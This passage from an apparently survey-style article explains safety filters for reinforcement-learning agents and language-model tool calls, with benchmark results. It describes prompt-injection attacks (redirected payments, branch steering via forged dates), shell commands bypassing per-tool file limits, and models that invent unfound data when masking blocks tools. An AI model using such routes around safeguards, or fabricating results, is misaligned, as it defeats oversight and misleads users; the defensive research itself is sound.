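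For some algorithms, training is also identical whether the filter acts during or after the choice. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for methods such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the policy outputs a probability distribution and the critic estimates only the value of states. A2C makes a proposal more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. The outcome is the same with a wrapper as with a layer, and the critic doesn't take the action as input. If both agents start with the same parameters and receive the same random draws, every update will therefore match.

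### Where the training signal disappears

The arrangements do differ for algorithms such as twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). In TD3, the policy outputs a single action and the critic estimates the value of each action in each state. Training shifts the policy's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

Suppose the best speed for the robot at 2 metres is 0.6 metres per second, and its network proposes 3. With a wrapper, the critic learns the value of proposals. All proposals above 1 metre per second have the same value, so an accurate critic is flat there and provides no gradient toward lower speeds.

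With a policy layer, the critic learns the value of executed actions, and its estimates can show that a speed below 1 would be better. But this signal has to pass back through the projection to reach the network. If the proposal changes from 3 to 2.9, the executed speed is still 1, so the projection multiplies the signal by zero.

When an action has several parts, the multiplier is a matrix called the Jacobian, which lists how much each part of the output changes with each part of the input. For the robot that can also move sideways, the Jacobian is

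[0 0]
[0 1]

The matrix is rank-deficient: it lets the sideways signal through but blocks the signal about the wall. In the corner, all four entries are zero, so no signal gets through.

Losing the signal through the Jacobian is more serious than losing it through a flat critic. The critic is completely flat only if it is accurate, and a neural network's errors usually leave some slope for the policy to follow. The Jacobian removes the signal however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to harm the policy layer more than the wrapper.

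### Penalties that restore the signal

The usual remedy for the wrapper is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With a weight w of 0.1, proposals of 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second receive penalties of 0.025, 0.4 and 8.1. The critic, which was flat, now slopes towards the safe set. It also accounts for future penalties, so the agent can learn to avoid states where the filter would have to correct it. However, the agent's goal now differs from the original task, and a large weight can make the agent too cautious.

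Adding a penalty to the reward does not fix the policy layer, because the signal still passes through the same Jacobian. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance directly to the policy network's loss, a term that Markgraf and colleagues call the per-sample loss. This term pulls the robot's proposal from 3 towards 1, but it falls to zero at the boundary, so it cannot push the proposal on to 0.6. It also does not account for later interventions.

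Their own remedy is a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates each proposal's total present and future penalties. Its signal bypasses the projection, so it still reaches the policy network when the first critic's signal is lost. It can also move a proposal past the boundary into the interior of the safe set.

### How the two arrangements performed

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks:

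- balancing a pendulum
- holding a drone steady in the presence of disturbances
- steering a point to a goal past three obstacles
- running a building's battery and heat pump, where the agent has to keep the indoor temperature near a target and the electricity bill low

The filters used controlled-invariant sets or directly computed sets of safe actions. None used a barrier function, although the theory applies to any convex set of safe actions, including those a barrier defines. The researchers trained each version seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the average returns for TD3, using the best weight for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

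| Task | Wrapper | Wrapper with penalty | Policy layer | Layer with per-sample loss | Layer with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the wrapper did clearly better than the layer in three tasks, and the layer did slightly better on the pendulum. Several of the layer's training runs never settled on a good policy, which fits the prediction that aliasing harms the layer more.

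With remedies, the layer had the best average return in every task except the drone, where the wrapper with a penalty was slightly ahead. Returns varied a lot between test episodes, with standard deviations of 10 or more for both leading drone versions. In the researchers' statistical tests, at least one repaired layer matched or beat the penalised wrapper in every task. The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, since each was tuned over four weights, while the versions without remedies had a single setting.

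The better remedy for the layer depended on whether the best safe action was on the boundary of the safe set or in its interior. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary, and the per-sample loss is enough to reach it. In the other three tasks, good performance and safety mostly go together, and the penalty critic did better because it can reach the interior.

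The weight strongly affected the wrapper's results. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 eliminated interventions but worsened the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building task, a weight of 1 also eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. For the drone, a weight of 2 cut interventions from 194 per episode to 46 and improved the return. In the navigation task, the same weight made both worse. For the layer, a higher return did not always mean fewer corrections. The drone's best result with the per-sample loss still involved 193 interventions per episode.

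With A2C, the wrapper and the layer without remedies produced the same figures in all four tasks, which is consistent with the proof. Penalties improved the wrapper's return from −177.1 to −24.6 on the pendulum and from −66.1 to −50.3 on the drone. They made little difference in the building task and slightly worsened the result in the navigation task.

The choice of algorithm sometimes mattered more than the position of the filter. In the navigation task, A2C without any remedy scored −19.5, better than every version of TD3, but on the pendulum it did far worse than all of them.

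The layer is also slower to train, because each update requires computing how the quadratic program's solution changes with the proposal. Without remedies, training took 3.6 times as long as with the wrapper in the navigation task, 6 times as long on the pendulum and about 12 times as long in the other two tasks. Markgraf and colleagues therefore recommend the plain wrapper as a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find, and the layer with remedies where the gain in return is worth the extra computing time. Their analysis leaves out proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, two popular algorithms whose updates would need separate proofs.

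## How does a filter override a choice already made?

The wrapper that Markgraf and colleagues recommend replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. This only works if a program can measure how far apart two actions are, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes may be impossible when the agent picks from a list. If the filter blocks a drone from flying north, for example, it isn't obvious whether hovering or dropping its package is closer to the original choice. When distance can't be measured, the filter needs another rule for choosing the substitute.

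### The post-posed shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build a post-posed shield from the same game and winning region W as a preemptive one. Only the last step differs. The shield takes the proposed action a as an extra input and returns a single action:

λ(g, l, a) = a, if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W
λ(g, l, a) = a′, otherwise

Here a′ is a safe action that the designer fixes in advance for each situation. Suppose the water tank is at 95 litres, its valve has been closed for a while, and the agent proposes opening the valve. The shield keeps it closed. The shield also updates its state with the executed action, so it still records the valve as closed.

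*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) concludes that the two kinds of shield are computationally the same. When its post-posed shield rejects a proposed action, it returns all the permitted alternatives without choosing among them.

The tank has only one alternative to opening the valve, but most agents have more. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice of replacement to the user and suggest a fixed action such as braking, the safe action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest estimated value. The filter can also pick a safe action at random.

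The choice of fallback can greatly change the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example, the policy gave three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first action was unsafe. If the third action is the fallback, it receives the first action's entire 0.5, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

| Method | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
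| Override, third action as fallback | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Override, random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Override, second action as fallback | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the third action as fallback, the agent takes its least preferred action most of the time.

It isn't clear which replacement rule is best in general. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that Ceusters and colleagues, working on energy systems, got better performance with a fail-safe action than with random safe ones. It also suggests that random replacement might do better in other tasks because it makes the agent try more of the safe actions.

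### Letting the agent rank its choices

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks one of its own only if every listed action is unsafe.

The result depends on how the agent makes its ranking. Suppose it draws an action from its probabilities, removes it, and draws again from the rest. After drawing the unsafe first action, it ranks the second action next with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The shield therefore executes the second action with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4, exactly as under the mask. So a ranking can give the same behaviour as a mask without the shield having to list the safe actions, provided the ranking is long enough to include a safe action.

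### The simplex architecture

Control engineers were overriding unsafe commands long before shields appeared in reinforcement learning. They call the practice run time assurance, a term that also covers filters based on barrier functions. One of its standard designs is the simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier.

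A simplex system has a main controller that performs the task and a backup controller that keeps the machine safe. When a monitor detects a command that would take the machine out of its safe set, a switch gives control to the backup. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft runs a complex controller that performs well in a wide range of conditions, alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

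*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that a simplex filter switches control to its backup, whereas a barrier filter adjusts the command gradually. Projection makes the car near the cliff brake at about 3.6 metres per second squared, while a simplex filter with full braking as its backup would make it brake at the full 5.

The backup may stay in control for many steps, so the designer also needs a rule for handing control back. If the main controller returns too early, it may trigger another takeover a moment later. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes three ways to derive the switching rule, all of which trade computing time against caution: formulas worked out in advance, proofs produced on demand, and fixed approximations of the safe set.

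### Writing down the safe set or simulating the backup

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explicit from implicit monitors. An explicit monitor uses a safe set that the designer defines by one or more inequalities. For the car, one inequality is enough: its distance from the edge must be at least its stopping distance.

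An implicit monitor has no such formula, so it simulates the proposed action followed by the backup. Suppose the car is 45 metres from the edge and the proposal is to hold its speed for another second. In the simulation, the car starts braking 25 metres from the edge. After one second of braking, it has 7.5 metres left and is still moving at 15 metres per second. It would travel 12.5 metres in the next second of braking, so it goes over the edge and the monitor rejects the proposal.

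Hamilton and colleagues used an implicit monitor for a simulated pendulum that an agent must keep within 1 radian of upright. The backup pushes the pendulum back with a force proportional to its tilt. At each step, the monitor first simulates the agent's command. If the resulting state is permitted, the monitor then simulates up to 100 steps of the backup, or five seconds of motion. The backup takes over if any simulated state breaks the limit. The monitor can stop early and accept the command if the simulated pendulum reaches the range of states in which training episodes begin.

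Explicit monitors are usually faster, because evaluating a formula takes less time than running a simulation. But Hamilton and colleagues note that it is hard to write down a safe set that is precise without being overly cautious, which makes implicit monitors easier to build.

Simulation can also reduce how much engineers have to prove in advance. Traditionally, they verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switch before the machine runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network, which would be difficult to verify. The method uses no information about the inner workings of either controller. In one case study, neural networks controlling F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft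 provably avoided collisions.

### What the learner records after an override

If a filter overrides an agent that is still learning, the reward comes from the action the filter executed, not the one the agent proposed. The designer then has to decide which of the two actions to credit with that reward.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares four ways to record such a step. Each record, called a learning tuple, contains the state, an action, the next state and a reward. Suppose the agent proposes the unsafe first action, the filter executes the third instead, and the environment returns a reward of 2. The designer has set a penalty of 5 for unsafe proposals.

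| Learning tuple | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | First (proposed) | 2 |
| Adaption penalty | First (proposed) | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Safe action | Third (executed) | 2 |
| Both | First, and third in a separate record | −3 and 2 |

With the naive tuple, the agent learns that proposing the first action is worth as much as proposing the third. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield always replaces the unsafe action with a safe one. The trained agent may well still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

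A penalty can teach the agent to avoid the first action without ever executing it. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so here too the shield has to stay on.

The safe-action tuple accurately records what happened but omits the action the agent proposed. If an agent keeps a table of estimated values and starts with a high estimate for the proposed action, overrides will never lower that estimate, and the agent could keep proposing the action indefinitely.

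This tuple causes another problem for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their training data come from the current policy. In the example, the policy gives the third action a probability of 0.2, but if that action were the fallback, it would make up 70 per cent of the recorded actions. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

The researchers tested the tuples on a simulated drone with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement with random safe actions and projection. It also outperformed the average of the agents trained without a filter. The safe-action tuple improved projection but worsened replacement, probably because replacement changes actions more. The benefit for projection may not generalize, since Pham and colleagues' robot arm never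 learned its task from corrected actions alone.

These results conflict with the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to tie the reward to the action the shield chose. The choice of algorithm may explain much of the disagreement. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found the harm most clearly with proximal policy optimisation, an on-policy method, and recommends the safe-action tuple only for off-policy methods.

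Hamilton and colleagues also favour a penalty, which they found to be the most effective option for agents that have to stay safe during training. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and judged them mainly by their performance with the filter off.

A penalty doesn't always help. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. The agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path, while the versions with a penalty or a single proposed action settled on worse ones. Ranking also lets the agent learn more from each step, because it can update its estimates for all three rejected actions and the executed one.

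A filter that simulates the future could provide still more information. Hamilton and colleagues describe a method that records the executed action with its real outcome, and the rejected action with an estimate of the reward and next state it would have produced. They left testing it to future work.

### Why replacements have to follow a fixed rule

Many learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best policy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. In this combined process, proposing an action that the shield overrides has the same effect as taking the replacement action.

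The argument requires the replacement rule to stay the same throughout training. If the shield replaced the first action with the third early in training and with the second later, the value of proposing the first action would change even in the same state. The rule may be random if its probabilities stay fixed. It may also depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the agent's ranking.

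This condition excludes some otherwise sensible designs. If a fallback picks the safe action with the highest estimated value, its pick will change as the agent revises its estimates. The agent can get the same result by submitting a ranking of actions based on those estimates. The proof covers the ranking version because the ranking is part of the agent's choice and the shield always applies the same rule to it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* rebuilds its shield as training provides more information about the environment, so its replacements can change too.

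### Agents that are already trained or closed to inspection

These questions about learning don't arise if the agent has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this the big advantage of a post-posed shield. The agent follows its fixed policy without needing any information about the shield. The shield needs only the agent's output, which it corrects where necessary.

One experiment tested a shield in the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent was a neural network whose only input was the screen. The shield treated the network as a black box, and read the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator. The submarine never broke either rule, and performed about as well as it did without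 the shield.

An override can also protect a robot trained in a simulator that differs from the real world. But *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that overriding may force the robot into safe but inferior actions. Most such shields don't intervene until the agent is about to act unsafely, and by then the better alternatives may be gone. For example, a car that could have changed lanes earlier may only be able to brake.

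### Undoing an action after it has run

In the most extreme case, the system lets the action run, inspects the result and restores the earlier state if something went wrong. Databases support this through rollback. A program's changes remain provisional until it commits them, and the database can discard them before then. The check can examine what the action did instead of having to predict it.

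However, a rollback only prevents harm if the system can reverse every effect of the action before anyone or anything relies on it. Reversing the command often doesn't reverse its effects. If the agent opens the tank's valve for a second, closing it again doesn't remove the water that flowed in. A program can restore a deleted file from a saved copy, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read. When the system can't reverse an action's effects in time, the filter has to decide before the action runs.

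## How can a language-model agent's options be cut before or while it writes a tool call?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws the next one. It writes a tool call in the same way, starting with the tool's name, such as "get_order_details", and then its arguments, such as an order number. The program around the model runs the tool once the call is complete.

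Developers can limit an agent's options before a classifier has a complete tool call to judge. They can decide in advance which tools and permissions the agent has, or block individual tokens while the model writes the call.

### Withholding tools

The simplest method is to start the agent without the tool. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) did this with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code has a launch setting that removes its file-editing tools. Codex had no such setting for one of its editing tools, so the researchers prompted the model not to use it, though they note that the model may not comply. This instruction is not a safety filter, because the tool still works if the model calls it.

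A fixed list has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it permits more than most of them need. Several systems therefore derive the permissions from each request. They mainly aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. If the system sets the permissions before the agent reads this material, the hidden text cannot change them. *ClawGuard* (2026), for example, gives a model only the system prompt and the user's task, and has it list the tools, web domains and file paths the task requires.

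*Progent* (2025) also starts from the user's request, but it can update its rules after a tool returns a result. This helps when the agent discovers partway through that it needs something else. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile instructions in a result may loosen the rules.

A list of allowed tool names is also too coarse. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker's message tells the agent to use a different account. The attack uses only the payment tool, which the agent must have to pay the bill, so permissions have to cover arguments as well as tool names.

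### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a system from 2025, splits the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one receives only the user's request and writes a short program containing the tool calls. The other extracts values from untrusted material but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each call against a policy. Injected text cannot add a call to the program, but it can alter a value, including one that determines which part of the program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this influence over the program's path branch steering. For example, if the program pays an invoice when it is overdue and files it otherwise, a forged date could trigger the payment.

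CaMeL depends on a model that can write working programs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) presents a simpler system for small models. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of some project notes to anna@example.com. A planner sees the request and the tool descriptions and lists up to ten calls. It fixes every "write" call (one that changes something) before the agent reads the notes. In this example, the only write call is the email.

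The agent then looks up the notes with read-only tools. The model fills any gaps in the planned calls by picking from a list of values found in the results. For fields that determine whom or what a call affects, such as recipients and amounts, the list contains only values stated in the user's request. The model also writes the text of the email. Finally, ordinary code checks each write call before it runs. The fixed plan and the shortened lists cut options before the model chooses, and the final check is a tool-call gate.

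Xu and colleagues tested five defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks involving email, chat, banking and travel. They used 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Thirteen were small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
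| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite stopped every attack, but the agents completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as they did without a defence. In 43 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the plan lacked a write call that the task needed. Another 8 to 12 per cent occurred because CapLite asked the user to confirm a value and the test provided no answer, though a real user could have replied.

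The other defences in the table rely on rules, plans or programs that the agent's own model writes. Progent's rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, yet they also blocked 25 to 77 per cent of the write calls that agents attempted under attack. CaMeL's main problem was that its programs often didn't run, and on one model up to 68 per cent of them failed in this way. Its results would probably be better with the large models it was designed for. On two Gemma models that wrote programs reliably, CaMeL's task completion rate under attack was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than CapLite's.

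CapLite's guarantee does not cover free text. Hostile notes could still change what the email to Anna says, though not who receives it.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) found a similar trade-off in AgentDojo records from a single model. A plan drawn from the user's objective alone cut attack success by about 93 per cent, but at least 15 per cent of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan omitted. ToolFence lets the agent request the missing permission in such cases. Such plans may help less with newer models. In a pilot for the auditing study, GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 injected instructions without a defence, although 20 runs of one known attack are weak evidence about a determined attacker.

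### Why a shell defeats a list of tools

An agent whose only tool is a shell can edit files, send data over the internet, and write and run new programs, because a shell runs whatever command the agent writes. Removing the file-editing tools from Claude Code does not stop it from changing files if it still has a shell. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that coding agents built on Gemini, Codex and Claude enforce file limits separately for each tool, and that shell commands bypass the limits in all three.

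Developers could withhold the shell, but agents do better with one. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell with a catalogue of specialised tools on 174 tasks in a simulated software company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.4 per cent with only the shell and 44.9 per cent with only the catalogue, while GPT-5.5 scored 67.1 and 45.3 per cent. On 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the shell's advantage was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points for Opus and 4.8 for GPT-5.5.

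Mak and colleagues suggest giving the agent a shell if developers can isolate the code it runs. If security rules require a fixed catalogue of tools, they suggest letting the agent write programs that can call only approved tools. Writing programs used fewer tokens than calling the tools one by one, but scored lower than using the shell in every comparison.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) enforces permissions below the level of tools by intercepting system calls, a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file. A forbidden request fails with a permission error, whichever tool or command made it. This filter acts after the agent has chosen its command.

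### Masking tokens as the model writes

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a rule. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the general algorithm:

1. The model computes a probability pⱼ for each token j in its vocabulary.
2. A checking program considers the text so far with token j added. It sets mⱼ to 1 if the result satisfies the constraints and to 0 if it doesn't.
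3. The program masks every token with mⱼ = 0, so that each token's new probability is mⱼpⱼ / Σₖmₖpₖ.
4. The model draws a token from the new probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats until the call is complete.

This is the same operation as masking in reinforcement learning, applied once per token. The filter acts before the model chooses each token, but during its choice of the tool call as a whole, because the tokens already written determine part of the call.

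Maninger and colleagues translated the documentation of web services into constraints of this kind. With these constraints, the models produced no illegal addresses, request methods or arguments. On a synthetic test set, the share of fully correct calls rose by an average of 209 per cent when the models wrote the whole call, and by 143 per cent when they were given the address and method. These constraints describe only a single well-formed call, so they cannot express a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier.

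### Rules about the order of calls

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules about sequences of calls. In one example, an online shop's agent must identify a customer before opening an order. The developer writes a rule that "get_order_details" requires an earlier call to "find_user_id_by_email" that found a user. The rule also requires that the order exist and belong to that user, which Agent-C checks in the shop's records.

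In one test, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a model that judges calls against a written policy, opened the order and disclosed its details without identifying her. With Agent-C, the model can start writing the same call. Agent-C checks the type of each argument as the model completes it, and has the model rewrite any that are wrong. Once the call has all its arguments, Agent-C passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The call passes if

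Ψ ∧ (τ followed by the new call)

is satisfiable, where Ψ stands for the rules and τ for the record of calls so far. Here it is not, because the record contains no identification. Agent-C discards the text back to the tool name, and the model tries again. If it runs out of attempts, it gets an error message.

The formula only requires that some continuation could still satisfy the rules. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent can open a file and carry on, because it could still close it later. Agent-C checks such requirements when the agent tries to finish.

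The solver checks a call only once all its arguments are written, so the temporal check is closer to a gate with retries than to enforcement during generation, as Kamath and colleagues describe it. The grammar and type checks do act on unfinished text. Providers of closed models don't expose all the token probabilities, so with these models Agent-C does all its checking after the model has written a complete call, and prompts it again if the call breaks a rule.

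Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen3-8B. Neither broke any rules. The version that goes back to the tool name completed 42.1 per cent of the retail tasks and took 359 output tokens per use of the agent, while reprompting completed 36.5 per cent and took 600.

The main experiments used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed without breaking a rule.

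| Model | Retail, no filter | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no filter | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5 | 52.8 | 14.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 53.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Some of the improvement comes from the scoring, since an unfiltered agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule along the way. In 17 further tests per domain, a simulated user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. These attempts succeeded in 2 to 29 per cent of runs without a filter, depending on the model and domain, and in none with Agent-C.

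The perfect record applies to the rules as the researchers formalised them. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 formalised the policy document instead, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same retail results with those rules.

### A shield that also suggests the next step

An agent told only that its call was blocked may keep repeating it. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observed this with several other filters and built a shield that also points the agent towards a permitted next step. Their example is a company's travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before booking, bans flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available.

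Language models first translate the manual into formal rules. The rule about checking the distance becomes

¬(booked_train ∨ booked_flight) W checked_distance

where W means "weak until": no booking may occur until the distance check, or ever, if the check never happens. A program then turns the rules into a game like the one for the water tank, except that the agent chooses tools and the environment chooses their results.

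For each state of the game, the program marks tools as unsafe if calling them would break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if calling them would bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. For example, at the start of a trip from Toronto to Chicago, both booking tools are unsafe and "check_distance" is progressing. Ending the task is also unsafe until a booking has succeeded.

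If the model's token probabilities are available, MENTOR can mask unsafe tool names. Because names can share a beginning, it blocks a token only if every name that could follow is unsafe. Masking token by token can make a safe but unlikely call the most likely one. Suppose the distance is 300 kilometres, so the agent may book a train but not a flight. The model gives "book_flight" a probability of 0.75, "book_train" 0.05 and "check_distance" 0.2. If "book_" is a single token, its probability is 0.8, and MENTOR has to allow it because it can lead to "book_train". The next mask blocks "flight", so the agent will book a train 80 per cent of the time. If complete names were masked instead, the agent would book a train only 20 per cent of the time (0.05 / 0.25).

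MENTOR also makes calls that make progress more likely. It adds ηb to the probability of each token that continues such a call, then rescales the probabilities. The constant η sets the strength of the boost, and b grows with every step on which the agent makes no such call. This goes beyond a safety filter because it changes the odds among permitted tools.

MENTOR masks each argument separately, so each finished call still has to pass a final check. If the manual allowed business class on one route but not another, "business" and both destinations would each be safe on their own, but the model could still choose business class on the wrong route. When an argument breaks a rule, a solver looks for a permitted value, such as economy class. The agent then receives a message with the broken rule and the corrected call. For closed models, MENTOR uses only the final check and these messages.

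Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five runs. The table shows the results in per cent for the two domains of the AgentOrca benchmark.

| Model | Bank: no shield | Bank: messages | Bank: with masking | Healthcare: no shield | Healthcare: messages | Healthcare: with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
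| Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |

Both versions helped every model, but messages alone worked better than the version with masking in all eight comparisons. This may be because the masks have to match each model's tool-call format exactly, and Anand and colleagues warn that a mismatch can produce unexpected text.

Masking did help Llama 3.1 on another benchmark, MANTRA, where the model sometimes had trouble acting on the messages. Its results rose from about 5–20 per cent to 30–60 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the closed models tested, improved from 62 to 77 per cent in one domain and from 34 to 61 per cent in another.

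MENTOR relies on a language model to translate the manual (the researchers used Claude Opus 5) and on a language-model "labeler" to turn free text into categories while the agent works. Either can make mistakes. If the labeler recorded a distance of 300 kilometres as over 500, for example, the shield would allow the flight.

### What masking can take away

A mask can also remove actions that its designer meant to keep. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a business system whose agents had to search for information and then report it in JSON. Six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters used their tools in every test when the JSON format was not enforced, but none of them used a tool when it was. GPT-5.4-mini, the one closed model tested, kept using its tools with the format enforced.

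The researchers traced the problem to the mask. A JSON answer has to begin with a curly bracket, but Qwen models begin a tool call with an angle bracket, so the mask blocked the call at its first character. Telling the models that they must use a tool made no difference. Further training on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because training changes a model's scores, which the mask then overrides. Some models invented the information they couldn't look up, and one filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results".

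Tool use returned to 100 per cent when the model ran twice, first with tools and no fixed format, then with the format and no tools.

Masking can also make a model less likely to decline when no tool fits. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models 200 queries in English and Korean, each in two versions. One version included a suitable tool among the ten offered, and the other left it out, making "None" the right answer. The mask allowed the ten tool names and "None", so the models could always decline. The table shows how masking changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with letting the models write freely.

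| Model | Language | Correctly declining | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The models got better at choosing a tool in all six cases but clearly worse at declining in four. This matters for safety when "None" is the agent's fallback. In English, the loss was much smaller for the largest model. Lee did not run the full comparison on models above 4 billion parameters.

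Constrained decoding also makes the model stop after a short answer, so Lee tested early stopping separately. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the end of the first line lowered the score on declining by 20 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. Across the experiment, the mask turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. Of those 698, 545 had previously contained no readable answer, so most of the gain came from making answers readable rather than from better judgement.

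## How are a language model's finished tool calls checked?

CapLite and MENTOR narrow a model's options while it works, but both still check each finished call before it runs. Many other systems rely only on that last check, called the tool-call gate. The check can be done by a set of written rules, another model or a person.

### The possible answers

A gate can allow the call, block it, repair it or refer it to a person. Repair is harder than it is for a robot. A robot's filter can replace almost any unsafe move with braking, but there is no standard tool call to substitute for a refund to the wrong account. Most gates therefore block the call, return a reason and let the agent propose something else.

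*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate with four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. A call with a warning still runs, while a call marked for review goes to a person or a second policy. The gate can also suggest a repair. For example, if the agent tries to let every user of a computer change a file (chmod 777), the gate suggests letting only the owner change it (chmod 755). If the gate itself fails, for instance because it can't reach the model that judges unclear cases, the verdict is review. A gate that allowed calls when it failed would offer no protection during an outage.

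### Written rules

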